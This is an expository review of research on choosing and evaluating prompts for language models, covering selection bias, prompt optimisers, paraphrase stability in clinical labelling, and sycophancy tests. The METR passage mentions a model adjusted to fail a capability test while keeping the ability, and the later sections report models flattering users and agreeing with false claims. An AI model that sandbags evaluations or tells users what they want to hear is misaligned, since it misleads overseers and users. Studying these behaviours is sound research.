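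They compared the two rules with a leave-one-seed-out test. They used each rule to choose a prompt based on four of the five sets, then recorded that prompt's accuracy on the fifth. They did this five times, leaving out a different set each time, and averaged the results.

Choosing prompts by the lower confidence bound instead of the mean gave higher accuracy in 6 of the 18 combinations of model, task and number of questions, the same accuracy in 8 and lower accuracy in 4. Two of the nine GSM8K combinations had lower accuracy, although Du and colleagues claim that the lower bound consistently matched or improved on the mean on that task. They also recommend it especially for small samples, but five of the six improvements came with 200 questions.

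The bound's average advantage was 0.4 points, and one result accounts for all of it. For Qwen on GSM8K with 50 questions, the bound raised accuracy from 22.8% to 31.2%. Over the other 17 combinations, the average difference was almost exactly zero.

The rule probably helps little in this kind of test. When answers are either right or wrong and the questions are a random sample, the standard deviation of a prompt's score depends only on its true accuracy and the number of questions. Two equally accurate prompts therefore have the same true standard deviation. If one prompt's scores vary less than the other's over four sets, the difference is due to chance, and the rule favors that prompt because of it.

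The Qwen results on GSM8K don't fit this pattern. Even with 200 questions, the accuracy of the chosen prompts had a standard deviation of 14 to 16 points between held-out sets, while random sampling would produce about 3. Something besides the choice of questions must have differed between the runs, perhaps how often the marking program could read the answer. The rule may have helped there by avoiding prompts that sometimes failed badly, but it would be better to find the cause of the variation.

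The study varied the questions but never the wording of a given prompt. Its results can therefore show whether a prompt's rank recurs on new questions, but not whether the winner would still win with a colon removed or a word replaced by a synonym. A tester could apply the same formula to several rewordings of each prompt. The standard deviation would then add information that the average lacks, because two prompts with the same average accuracy can differ in how much rewording affects them. But the formula penalises uncertainty about the mean. It divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of versions, so the penalty shrinks toward zero as the tester adds rewordings. Someone who wants to avoid fragile prompts would do better to subtract the standard deviation without dividing it, or to compare the prompts' lowest scores.

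### Choosing with five examples

Five years earlier, *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) had tried a similar penalty without success. At the time, researchers often praised large models for learning a task from a handful of examples. Perez and colleagues objected that these researchers had often used many more labelled examples to choose the prompt. They tested how well one could choose a prompt using only the handful.

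The study tested nine models, from a small version of GPT-2 to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, on 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born. Each kind had about 12 candidate prompts and five labelled examples. In cross-validation, the model is given four of the examples and predicts the fifth, repeating this until it has predicted each example once. The method then selects the prompt that gives the correct answers the highest probability.

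Prompts chosen in this way scored 5 to 7 points below the best available prompt and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one. For most models, the chosen prompt beat the average prompt 56% of the time, and about a quarter of the choices lowered accuracy by around 13%. Using up to 40 examples brought no clear improvement. Penalising prompts whose results varied across example orders didn't help either. With GPT-3, the chosen prompt beat the average one 50% of the time without the penalty and 51% with it.

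Perez and colleagues identified the best prompt by its accuracy on the test questions. Choosing the highest score this way also favors prompts that did well by chance, so the true gap is probably smaller than 5 to 7 points. This bias doesn't affect the comparison with the average prompt, which shows how little five examples help in choosing a prompt.

### Programs that search for prompts

Many developers now automate the search with a prompt optimiser, a program that has a language model write candidate prompts and tests them on sample questions. GEPA, a widely used optimiser, also shows the model records of failed attempts so it can work out what went wrong and revise the prompt. Other optimisers use reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the prompts.

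In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) tested how much these additions contribute. His control repeatedly shows a fixed model a few random examples of the task, has it write a prompt, and scores that prompt on 15 to 50 validation questions (questions set aside for choosing between candidates). It then keeps the prompt with the best score. On text classification, this came within half a point of an optimiser that used reinforcement learning, at about a third of the cost. Averaged over six harder tasks with GPT-4.1 mini, it equalled GEPA with fewer than half as many test runs, though GEPA did better on several tasks that required more reasoning. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, the control tried 20 prompts on 50 questions each, very close to the invented example above.

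If much of an optimiser's success comes from keeping the best of many candidates, the winner's validation score should be too high. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) measured this inflation in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. They used the optimiser GEPA to improve the prompts of an agent that searches documents and writes reports with citations. Judge models and fixed checks scored each report from 0 to 1. GEPA learned from 24 training tasks and chose among seven candidates, including the original, on 24 validation tasks. They then tested the original and the winner on 500 tasks about other topics.

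| Average score | 24 validation tasks | 500 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 0.672 | 0.702 |
| Winning prompts | 0.874 | 0.781 |
| Gain | 0.202 | 0.079 |

The improvement was real, but the validation tasks overstated it by a factor of about 2.6. Two further runs of the optimiser also produced real gains, though smaller than those in validation: 0.130 compared with 0.290, and 0.112 compared with 0.147.

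Lumer and colleagues conclude that the winning prompt's validation score was high because they chose it using few tasks and a noisy judge. They also tested for memorisation, since nearly half of the prompt was a list of training questions with their answers. On those same 24 questions, the prompt gained only 0.090, about the same as on new topics, so the list apparently did not help. The list could hardly have raised the validation score either, because the validation tasks covered different topics from the training tasks.

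The numbers are consistent with that. Individual task scores had a standard deviation of about 0.29, so the standard error over 24 tasks was 0.06. If seven candidates were equally good and their errors were independent, the winner's score would be about 0.08 too high. The winner's score actually dropped by 0.093 from validation to new tasks. The remaining 0.03 of the gap arose because the original prompts happened to score lower on the validation tasks than on the new ones, which made the improvement look larger.

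In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 optimised prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the validation questions and 5.2 on the test questions. The optimiser had also used the validation questions as feedback, so some of the difference may come from tailoring the prompts to them. A larger sample can make the gap very small. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) refined prompts on 150 clinical notes and found little difference on another 150 held back until the end, although it measured agreement between prompts rather than accuracy.

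An optimiser can also make a prompt worse while appearing to improve it. Suppose an edit lowers true accuracy by 5 points, and the standard error of the measured change is also 5 points. It will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* calculates that in those cases the measured change is about 7.6 points too high on average, so a loss of 5 points appears as a gain of 2.6. A program that tries many harmful edits and keeps whatever seems to help will accept some of them.

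*MAGE* (2026) reports a much larger failure. The original prompt scored 62.4%, but prompts that GEPA had tuned on 30 examples scored 34.0%. The test set had only 50 questions, but a 28-point gap is too large to be mainly noise. A few unlucky edits would rarely lower the score this much, so the tuned prompts had probably become too specific to the 30 examples, as the paper suggests, or had broken something else, such as the form of the answer.

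### Gains on one measure and losses on another

Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, tested whether optimising a prompt damages the form of the answers. The original prompts contained requirements that the optimisers' target score didn't check, such as giving valid citations in a JSON object. Han and Kim recorded their hypotheses and criteria before running GEPA and two other optimisers. On HotpotQA, the optimised prompts raised the share of exactly correct answers by 21 to 34 percentage points, but the share that met the citation requirement fell by 11 to 42 points, depending on the optimiser.

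The cause was narrower than Han and Kim had expected. The optimised prompts led the model to reason before writing the JSON object, and between 14% and 47% of replies reached the researchers' 200-token limit before any answer appeared. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, these failures disappeared, citations and other content were almost as good as before, and accuracy rose further. The explanation came from an analysis they hadn't planned, but they tested it directly by raising the limit. A developer whose software imposes a short limit would still have shipped a prompt that scored higher but often returned nothing usable.

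A prompt can also do well on new questions from the same source but poorly on related questions from elsewhere. *TextReg* (2026) calls this "prompt distributional overfitting" and associates it with prompts that grow longer as the optimiser adds narrow instructions. Testing on more questions from the original source won't reveal the problem.

### Scoring the winner on fresh questions

To avoid an inflated winning score, researchers can choose the prompt on one set of questions and score it on another set that they didn't use to choose it. The winner's luck on the first set doesn't carry over, so its score on the second is as likely to be too low as too high, and is unbiased at any sample size. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that this separation is necessary even though the model learns nothing from the questions,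 because the bias comes from the researcher's choice.

The second test takes few runs because it covers only the winner and the original prompt, not all twenty. Running both on the same questions also gives a fair estimate of the improvement. With 400 fresh questions, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of 2.3 points. In the example with twenty equal prompts and a correlation of 0.5, a tester who relied on the first set alone would need about 3,700 questions to keep the expected overstatement below 1 point.

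Fresh questions stop being a fair test once someone uses them to choose a prompt. A tester who dislikes the result, tries the runner-up on the same questions and reports the better score has made a new selection. Chen's text classification comparison did this on a small scale. Following the earlier study he was auditing, he kept the five prompts with the highest training scores and reported the best of their test scores. He notes that this makes the scores optimistic, but it treats both methods alike.

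A small set of questions can also fail to distinguish between good prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development questions right, but their scores on 120 other questions differed by more than 8 points.

If questions are scarce, the tester can split them in half at random, choose the best prompt on one half, score it on the other, and average the results over many splits. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared this method with reporting the winner's score on the same questions used to choose it. They tuned prompts for 11 open models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The winner's score on the questions used to choose it was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the optimiser.

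Those figures overstate the bias because the reference is a weighted average over all the prompts on the shortlist, not the winner's true accuracy. The weights are almost equal (a prompt that scores 40% gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 30%), so much of the difference is the winner's real advantage over a typical prompt. The repeated splits give a better comparison because they also pick a single winner but score it on questions that weren't used to pick it. Their results were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the winner's reported score, which is a more plausible size for the bias in this experiment.

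Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, correct the score without a second set of questions. They study leaderboards of models, but the calculation, a variant of the bootstrap, would be the same for a fixed list of prompts. For SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks, it works as follows:

1. The program draws 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and finds the model with the highest score on them.
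2. It subtracts that model's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the draw.
3. It repeats this 5,000 times and averages the differences.
4. It multiplies the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because a sample of 500 has less noise than one of 268. The result is the estimated overstatement.

The two leading models had tied at 79.2%, and the correction lowered their score to 78.3%. This change is small, but it is larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the top score in 2025.

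To check the method, Xu and colleagues split the tasks of 14 benchmarks in half many times, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other. The winner's score was off by 2.4 points on average before the correction and by 0.7 after it. Both errors are larger than they would be on the full benchmarks, because each half has fewer tasks. The method assumes that the list of candidates was fixed in advance, so it can't correct for an optimiser that rewrote its prompts after seeing results on the same questions.

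### When the maximum is the right figure

Mizrahi and colleagues advise using the maximum score for a fixed template, which makes sense for a developer who will deploy one exact prompt. The other nineteen prompts will never be deployed, so an average that includes them doesn't measure what users will get. The advice holds only while the model version also stays fixed and the test questions resemble the real ones. The developer should still report the chosen prompt's score on questions that weren't used to choose it.

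When several prompts are nearly tied on accuracy, the developer can choose the shortest, or the one whose results vary least under rewording, and lose little or no expected accuracy. If two prompts are tested on the same 200 questions and only one of them is right on 20% of those questions, a 2-point lead is smaller than its standard error of about 3 points.

The highest score across prompts is also useful for comparing models. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) found that optimising the prompt separately for each model changed the models' ranking and which one a developer would select. A company that will tune its prompt after choosing a model should compare the models using tuned prompts. But the study didn't repeat its optimisation runs, so some of the changes in ranking may be due to chance in the prompt search.

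Safety evaluators look for the highest score for a different reason. They want to know what a model could do for someone who works hard to get the most out of it, and a single clumsy prompt may hide a dangerous ability. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI systems for such abilities, published guidelines on capability elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance through prompting, tools and further training. METR advises evaluators to use the highest-performing version of the model and its surrounding software, partly because users of a widely deployed model will try many approaches, and partly because a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the test while keeping the underlying ability.

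Under the guidelines, evaluators still improve the set-up on one set of tasks, the development set, and score it on another, the test set. A much higher score on the development set suggests that they have fitted the set-up too closely to those tasks. On the test set, they may repair or discount superficial failures, such as a software bug or a refusal that a little training would remove, but not failures of reasoning or knowledge. METR described these recommendations as informed guesses that it had not yet tested in a full evaluation.

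A twenty-first prompt might score higher than the best of the twenty, so even a well-measured maximum is not an upper bound. Evaluators who need an upper bound therefore add a safety margin for improvements they didn't find. Under METR's guidelines, they also have to declare that they know of no easy way to raise the score dramatically.

Trying more prompts also tends to raise the best score through luck alone. In the example with shared questions, the best of 100 equally good prompts would score about 4 points higher than the best of 5, so a model whose developer tried 100 prompts could appear better than an equally capable one tested with 5. Testing the chosen prompts on fresh questions removes that advantage, but the longer search may also have found a prompt that really is better. Perez and colleagues recommend that researchers report every prompt they considered and how they chose among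 them, so readers can judge how much of a model's lead may come from the search.

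## Accuracy against stability in reading clinical records

A developer who picks a prompt only for its accuracy doesn't learn how well it will work once someone rewords it. In *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026) built an optimiser that rewards stability as well as accuracy. Clinical abstraction means reading the free text of patient records and assigning fixed labels, such as the subtype of a disease. In this field, a vendor often supplies a prompt, a hospital adapts it, and local staff adjust it again, so the prompt in use may differ from the one tested.

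### Three tasks and a flip rate

Two of the tasks use MedAlign, a benchmark built from real medical records. To build it, Fleming, Lozano and colleagues (2023) collected 983 instructions that 15 clinicians had written for an imagined assistant, such as "Has she ever been on a statin before?" They matched some of these with anonymised records, and clinicians judged the replies of six models.

In the applicability task, a model reads an instruction and evidence from a patient's record, and decides whether the record supports the instruction. A question about an infant's smoking history, for example, would not apply. In the correctness task, the model also reads another model's reply and predicts whether clinicians judged it correct. In the third task, the model reads neurology notes about patients with multiple sclerosis and picks one of six labels: four forms of the disease, "not documented"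 and "unknown".

To measure stability, Kolbeinsson and colleagues had a language model write three paraphrases of each prompt. They compared each example's label under the original prompt with its label under each paraphrase. With 50 examples, this gives 150 comparisons, and the flip rate is the share in which the labels differ. A flip rate of 30% could therefore mean that 30% of the examples changed under all three paraphrases, or that 90% changed under only one paraphrase each.

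They first compared a set of prompts for Llama 3 70B on the applicability task. Prompts with similar accuracy had very different flip rates, and some of the most accurate prompts were unstable. Part of this variation may be luck, because each prompt had its own three paraphrases, and one awkward paraphrase can raise the flip rate considerably. Larger models tended to be both more accurate and more stable, but users still have to choose which prompt to use with them.

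### Adding stability to the score

The optimiser gives each prompt a single score:

score = accuracy weight × accuracy − stability weight × flip rate

Like GEPA, the program shows a language model the current prompt's failures and has the model write new candidates. Here the failures include both wrong answers and examples whose labels changed under the paraphrases. The program keeps the best candidate if it scores higher than the current prompt, then searches again. It stops after a fixed number of rounds or after several rounds without improvement.

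The researchers compared two settings. One rewarded accuracy alone, and the other gave accuracy and stability a weight of 0.5 each, so lowering the flip rate by one point counted as much as raising accuracy by one point. They ran each setting with three random seeds, using the same 50 examples for a given task every time.

| Task and model | Accuracy, accuracy-only search (%) | Accuracy, joint search (%) | Flip rate, accuracy-only search (%) | Flip rate, joint search (%) |
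|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.7 | 78.7 | 7.8 | 4.7 |
| Applicability, Llama 4 Maverick | 63.3 | 52.7 | 30.9 | 3.6 |
| Applicability, GPT-OSS-20b | 65.3 | 64.7 | 24.9 | 24.2 |
| Correctness, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.0 | 65.3 | 8.9 | 1.8 |
| Correctness, Llama 4 Maverick | 60.7 | 57.3 | 22.9 | 16.9 |
| Correctness, GPT-OSS-20b | 58.0 | 53.3 | 45.3 | 26.2 |
| Subtype, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3 | 84.0 | 7.3 | 8.2 |
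| Subtype, Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7 | 68.0 | 22.0 | 19.6 |
| Subtype, GPT-OSS-20b | 87.3 | 88.0 | 17.1 | 15.6 |

The joint search gave a lower flip rate in eight of the nine task-model pairs, and lower accuracy in seven. Several of these gains in stability were tiny, such as the 0.7 points for GPT-OSS-20b on applicability. Only Maverick on applicability and GPT-OSS-20b on correctness gained far more stability than the variation between seeds, and Haiku on correctness was borderline.

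In three pairs, the accuracy-only search ended with a higher joint score than the joint search, which was designed to raise that score. For Maverick on the subtype task, the joint search lowered the flip rate by 2.4 points but also lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, a net loss when the two are weighted equally. Where each search ended probably depended heavily on which candidates the language model happened to write.

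Fifty examples is also a small sample. At an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 7 points, and the variation between seeds doesn't capture this error because every run used the same examples. The optimiser also chose prompts using the same examples used to report their results, so selection bias probably inflates the accuracy of the first setting and the stability of the second. Kolbeinsson and colleagues describe no human check of the paraphrases and no repeats of identical prompts, so some flips may come from changes in meaning or run-to-run variation.

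All four researchers work for Century Health, which runs a clinical abstraction system called CHARM and now measures flip rates before releasing new prompts for it. They therefore have a commercial interest in the method, although they list most of these limits themselves.

### What the same trade did to two models

On applicability, the joint search lowered Haiku's accuracy by 4 points, or 2 of the 50 examples, and its flip rate by 3.1 points. With three runs per setting, chance could explain either change, since the standard deviation between seeds was 2.5 to 4.7 points for accuracy and 1.7 to 2.5 points for the flip rate. Haiku was accurate and fairly steady under both settings, so a hospital could reasonably use either prompt.

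Maverick's flip rate fell from 30.9% to 3.6%, the largest improvement in the study, and its new prompts were even more stable than Haiku's. But its accuracy with those prompts was only 52.7% on a yes/no question. The prompts probably led Maverick to give the same answer to nearly every example, which keeps the flip rate low whether or not the model uses the record.

This explanation is an inference, and it depends on how many examples had each label, which Kolbeinsson and colleagues don't report. They call the sample "stratified", which can mean equal numbers of each label or the same proportions as in the full dataset. If the sample had 25 examples with each label, a model that always gave the same answer would get 25 right, which is close to Maverick's results. Its average of 52.7% fits 26, 26 and 27 right answers in the three runs.

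Giving the same answer every time would explain Maverick's 52.7% only if about half of the examples were labeled "yes". The closest published figure is from Fleming and colleagues, who found a relevant record for 74% of the instructions meant for patients in general. If the sample kept that proportion, a constant answer would score either 74% or 26%, and Maverick's score would need another explanation, such as a rule that it applied consistently but wrongly. Haiku scored 82.7% on the same examples, so the labels are at least predictable. A count of Maverick's "yes" and "no" answers would show whether it gave a constant answer.

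In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) found a clearer case of the same problem in models that answer yes/no questions about chest X-rays. One model answered "yes" to 89.6% of the questions. They point out that such a model rarely changes its answer when someone rewords the question, but is of little use to a doctor.

The joint score can reward this behaviour. With equal numbers of each label, a constant answer has 50% accuracy and no flips, which gives a score of 0.5 × (50 − 0) = 25. Maverick's prompts from the accuracy-only search score 0.5 × (63.3 − 30.9) = 16.2, and those from the joint search score 24.6. An optimiser that came across the instruction "always answer yes" would therefore select it over Maverick's prompts from either search. Haiku's prompts score about 37, so the instruction would not replace them.

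However, Maverick's original accuracy was less valuable than it looks. On a yes/no question, every flip makes a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. If flips were equally common among right and wrong answers, the prompts from the accuracy-only search would average only about 55% accuracy when paraphrased. The joint search lowered accuracy by 10.6 points on the exact wording, but perhaps by only 2 or 3 points on wordings other people might use.

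A developer could avoid rewarding constant answers by setting a minimum accuracy, or by counting only the examples that a model gets right under every wording. Faghih and colleagues use this stricter count. They also report the reliability gap, which is the difference between the share of examples a model gets right under at least one wording and the share it gets right under every wording. A model that always gives the same answer has a gap of zero, so the gap, like the flip rate, rewards constant answers. That model's strict score would still be only 50%, which would reveal the problem.

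The published averages don't show which of Maverick's prompts would do better on the strict count. The result could be anywhere from 42% to 53% for the joint search and from 0% to 63% for the accuracy-only search, depending on which examples flipped.

On the correctness task, always giving the same answer sets a similar baseline. Clinicians judged an average of 46% of the replies correct across the six models in MedAlign, so always answering "incorrect" would score about 54% on a sample with the same mix. GPT-OSS-20b scored between 53% and 58%, and Maverick between 57% and 61%. With scores this close to the baseline, finding out whether these models can do the task matters more than making their answers steadier.

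### Why confidence can't replace a rewording test

Testing paraphrases takes extra calls, which could be avoided if a model's confidence showed which answers were unstable. Kolbeinsson and colleagues examined this on the applicability task with MedGemma 4B, a medical model whose probabilities they could read. They measured confidence as the margin between the probabilities of the two labels. Answers that never flipped usually had a margin close to 1, while unstable answers had lower and more varied margins.

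The rank correlation between confidence margin and stability was only 0.204 (p = 0.056). If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Squaring the correlation shows that the ranking by confidence margin accounts for about 4% of the variation in the ranking by stability. The p-value implies a sample of roughly 90 examples, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.4.

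Sadanandan and Behzadan obtained a stronger result with 861 chest X-ray questions and about five paraphrases of each. They used a version of MedGemma 4B they had trained further to answer consistently. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which for a yes/no answer is highest when the two probabilities are equal. In pairs of one answer that flipped and one that didn't, the flipped answer had the higher entropy 82% of the time.

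The two studies' results are closer than these figures suggest. About 13% of the X-ray answers flipped, and with so few flips, a success rate of 82% corresponds to a rank correlation of only about 0.38. That is within the range consistent with the smaller study.

Even the stronger relationship leaves many unstable answers undetected. When Sadanandan and Behzadan set aside the least certain 20% of answers, the flip rate among the rest fell from 12.1% to 5.7%. By these figures, the system still kept more than a third of the unstable answers. The error rate also fell, from 8.6% to 3.3%, so the method is a useful first check that takes little computation. But it requires access to the model's probabilities, so Kolbeinsson and colleagues couldn't have used it in their optimisation test, where they received only labels from the three models.

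Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, doesn't guarantee stability either. Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions with 70% confidence in each answer and gets 70 right. Under another wording, it is again 70% confident in each answer and gets 70 right, but it misses 30 entirely different questions. The model is perfectly calibrated under both wordings, yet 60 of its answers have changed. Calibration describes a group of answers under one prompt, so it can't show whether another prompt would change the individual answers.

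The X-ray study also shows that accuracy and stability can improve together. Before the extra training, MedGemma was right on 78.7% of the questions and changed its answer to 74% of them under at least one paraphrase. Training aimed at both goals raised accuracy to 91.4% and lowered the flip rate to 13%. This required changing the model's weights, while Kolbeinsson and colleagues changed only the prompt. However, accuracy on questions from the hospital dataset used for training fell from 84.7% to 80.6%.

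### Gene lists that never varied between runs

Repeating an identical prompt is an even weaker test of reliability than rewording it. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave three models a table of genes from a lung cancer study. The table listed how much each gene's activity differed between two groups of tissue samples and how strong the statistical evidence for the difference was. One prompt asked for the 20 most promising of 127 borderline genes. Riasat ran every prompt ten times at temperature 0.

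| Genes in common, out of 20 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between repeats of one prompt | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| With the statistical reference list | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| Between two wordings of the prompt | 17 | 3 | 20 |

Each of the three models returned the same list in every repeat, but the lists differed greatly between models. Changing the wording replaced 17 of the 20 genes on Gemini's list.

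The two wordings give different instructions, although Riasat describes them as semantically equivalent. The first instruction is to consider both the size of the difference and the statistical evidence. The second is to rank mainly by size and use the evidence only to break ties. A model that follows them may well need to return different genes, so Gemini's change isn't necessarily a fault. The paper acknowledges that the prompts differ in emphasis, and that difference makes the result poor evidence of sensitivity to wording alone.

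The reference list has a similar problem because it ranks the genes only by statistical evidence, although the prompt specifies both criteria. Gemini's perfect match suggests that it applied only one of them, and GPT-5.2 may have matched the list less closely partly because it followed the prompt.

Claude gave the same list in every repeat and under both wordings, but the list contained none of the reference genes. On another prompt, it returned 20 gene names per run that weren't in the table. When the prompt asked for genes below a strict significance threshold, none qualified, so the right answer was an empty list. Claude scored 0, which means it named some anyway. Riasat treats the invented names as hallucinations, though a fault in how the table reached the model could also have produced them. A tester who checked only stability would still have ranked Claude first.

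### A healthcare study that mixes up its measures

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested five general and medical models on 100 questions from MedMCQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. One set of prompts replaced medical terms with synonyms, and another changed the sentence structure. Every model's scores fell slightly. For Llama 3, the share of valid responses fell from 99.4% to 96.2% with synonyms and 94.8% with changed structure.

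The paper's conclusion describes similar figures, a fall from 98–99% to 94–95%, as accuracy, but the paper's own formula defines them as response rates, which count valid responses whether or not they are correct. The other main scores measure how closely a reply resembles the reference answer, so they can miss a single "not" that reverses a diagnosis, as Alkaeed acknowledges. Some substitutions also changed the meaning, such as replacing "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope".

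The study also does not report how many individual answers changed, so it measures neither accuracy nor stability well. Its conclusion that small changes in phrasing can alter clinical advice is plausible given the other studies, but its data add little support.

### Accurate prompts and fast programs

A prompt can also do well on accuracy and badly on another quality of the result. Alarifi and Alam (2026), in *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming*, wrote five tasks in nine styles and had GPT-5.5 solve each version nine times. Three tasks came from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students that gives partial credit. The other two measured speed by the largest input a program could handle within one second. The table gives average scores out of 100.

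| Prompt style | Accuracy | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Competition against other solvers | 47.5 | 73.3 |
| Direct commands | 46.5 | 68.7 |
| Plan the algorithm first | 42.3 | 75.5 |
| Checklist | 41.0 | 70.0 |
| Formal statement | 40.4 | 76.0 |
| As short as possible | 39.0 | 72.8 |
| Reasoning in stages | 37.3 | 73.0 |
| Define every symbol first | 37.3 | 78.5 |
| Explanation for a student | 37.2 | 72.1 |

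Direct commands ranked second on accuracy and last on speed, while defining every symbol ranked eighth on accuracy and first on speed. The rank correlation between accuracy and speed was −0.17 (p = 0.67), so there is no evidence that the more accurate prompts also produced faster programs.

These results don't show that accuracy and speed are unrelated either. With nine prompts, a correlation must be at least about 0.7 in either direction to be statistically significant, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.75 to 0.55. Alarifi and Alam note that they could have detected only a strong relationship.

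The rankings being compared are also unreliable. Prompt style had a significant effect on only two of the five tasks after correction for multiple testing. One was a speed task on which later programs may have run slower because the laptop had heated up. On the other speed task, results varied far more between runs of the same prompt than between prompts. This random variation pulls a correlation toward zero, so a real relationship would be hard to see even with more prompts.

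The speed score also partly measures accuracy, because a program that gave a wrong answer or crashed scored zero. With nine runs, one failure lowers a prompt's average by about a ninth. The shortest prompt had the highest median on one speed task, at 91.8, but one failed run reduced its mean to 80.3, which ranked sixth. A developer who can test each program and discard the failures would care more about the median, while someone who has to run the first program the model writes would care more about the mean.

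## Framing in tests of honesty, sycophancy and advice

Most of the tests described so far had an answer key, so when two wordings produced different answers, the tester could often tell which was wrong. Questions like whether to end a relationship or repeal a policy have no answer key. If a model's advice on these questions changes with the wording, the tester has to decide whether the new wording gave the model a good reason to change it.

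Tone makes that decision harder. A change of tone that is irrelevant in a test of knowledge can, in a test of behaviour, be a hint about how to respond. The boiling point of ethanol is the same whether the person asking is calm or frantic, but a sensible adviser might reply more gently, or ask more questions, if someone sounds frantic about leaving a job.

### What testers count as sycophancy

*Ask don't tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as a model's tendency to favour replies that affirm the user over critical engagement. An earlier paper, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), defined it more narrowly as following the user's opinion even when it isn't objectively correct. It found that models agreed with plainly false sums when the user endorsed them, although they could otherwise recognise the sums as wrong. Agreeing with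 a false sum is clearly an error, but a model that agrees with a user's debatable opinion might have taken the same side anyway.

User ratings can't replace the missing answer key. Cheng (2025) found that people rated sycophantic replies higher in quality and trusted the model more, even though those replies made them more convinced they were in the right.

Testers therefore describe the behaviour they want to detect and have a judge model look for it. Anthropic's classifier, described in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. Topic and phrasing vary together in real conversations, so we can't tell from these figures which caused the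 difference.

A controlled test keeps the topic fixed and changes only the framing. *SyPS* (2026) does this by adding sentences to a neutral request, such as "I am completely sure my approach to this is the right one" or "I really need you to tell me my view on this is reasonable". The first is a hint, because a confident person may know something relevant. The second nearly changes the task, because it asks for a particular reply. A model that reassures the user is doing what they asked, but it may have to misrepresent its assessment to do so.

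### Stating an opinion instead of asking

Dubois and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, had GPT-5 write 40 yes/no questions on debatable matters in four areas: hobbies, social relationships, mental health and medicine. One was whether pineapple is an acceptable pizza topping in Italian cuisine. GPT-5 also rewrote each question as ten claims. Two were plain statements, one for each side. The other eight began with "I believe", "I am convinced", "The user believes" or "The user is convinced", each used once for each side.

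GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of the 440 prompts ten times. Two judge models then scored every reply for sycophancy from 0 to 15, giving up to 3 points each for excessive agreement, flattery, avoiding disagreement, tailoring the reply to the user's preferences and seeking approval.

The researchers estimated how each framing affected the odds that a reply would score above any given level. Their published coefficients give these ratios.

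| Change in the prompt | Odds of a higher sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| From a question to a plain statement | × 16 |
| From a plain statement to a belief | × 2.4 |
| From a belief to a conviction | × 1.1 |
| From "the user" to "I" | × 1.2 |

The paper reports that sycophancy rose with the user's certainty, but it was only slightly higher when users said they were "convinced" of a claim than when they said they "believed" it. By far the largest change came from users making a claim at all.

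Part of that change comes from how it was measured. A neutral question contains no opinion, so a reply has little to agree with or avoid contradicting, and the judges have less to mark down. The comparisons among the different kinds of claim don't have this problem, and they found much smaller effects.

The size of the main effect is also unclear. Dubois and colleagues report a gap of 24 percentage points between questions and claims, which would be about 3.6 points on the 0–15 scale. But the median score was only 1. If that median covers the same replies, the higher-scoring half would have to average almost 6 to produce such a gap. *Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study for general readers, reports that most scores clustered at the low end. The 24 percentage points may therefore measure something other than a difference between average scores, although the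 direction of the effect is not in doubt.

The design would allow a stricter test that needs no rubric or answer key. If a model agrees with one user that pineapple is acceptable and with another that it isn't, it must be following the user in at least one case. The published results average the affirmative and negative versions, so they don't show how often this happened.

GPT-4o was the most sycophantic of the three models and GPT-5 the least, with GPT-4o's replies having 4.8 times the odds of a higher sycophancy score than GPT-5's. The choice of judge mattered almost as much. Replies had about 4.2 times the odds of a higher score when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge instead of GPT-5.

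### Turning the statement back into a question

If questions produce less sycophancy, a program can rewrite the user's statement as a question before the model answers it. Dubois and colleagues tested a two-step version, in which one model writes the question and a second model answers it, and a one-step version, in which a single model does both. They compared these with an instruction to reply "without being sycophantic" and with a control that kept the rest of the prompt the same.

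| Method | Odds of a higher score, compared with the control |
|---|---|
| Two-step rewriting | divided by 5.4 |
| One-step rewriting | divided by 2.6 |
| Instruction not to be sycophantic | divided by 1.9 |

Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" had a much smaller effect, dividing the odds by about 1.3 in a separate comparison.

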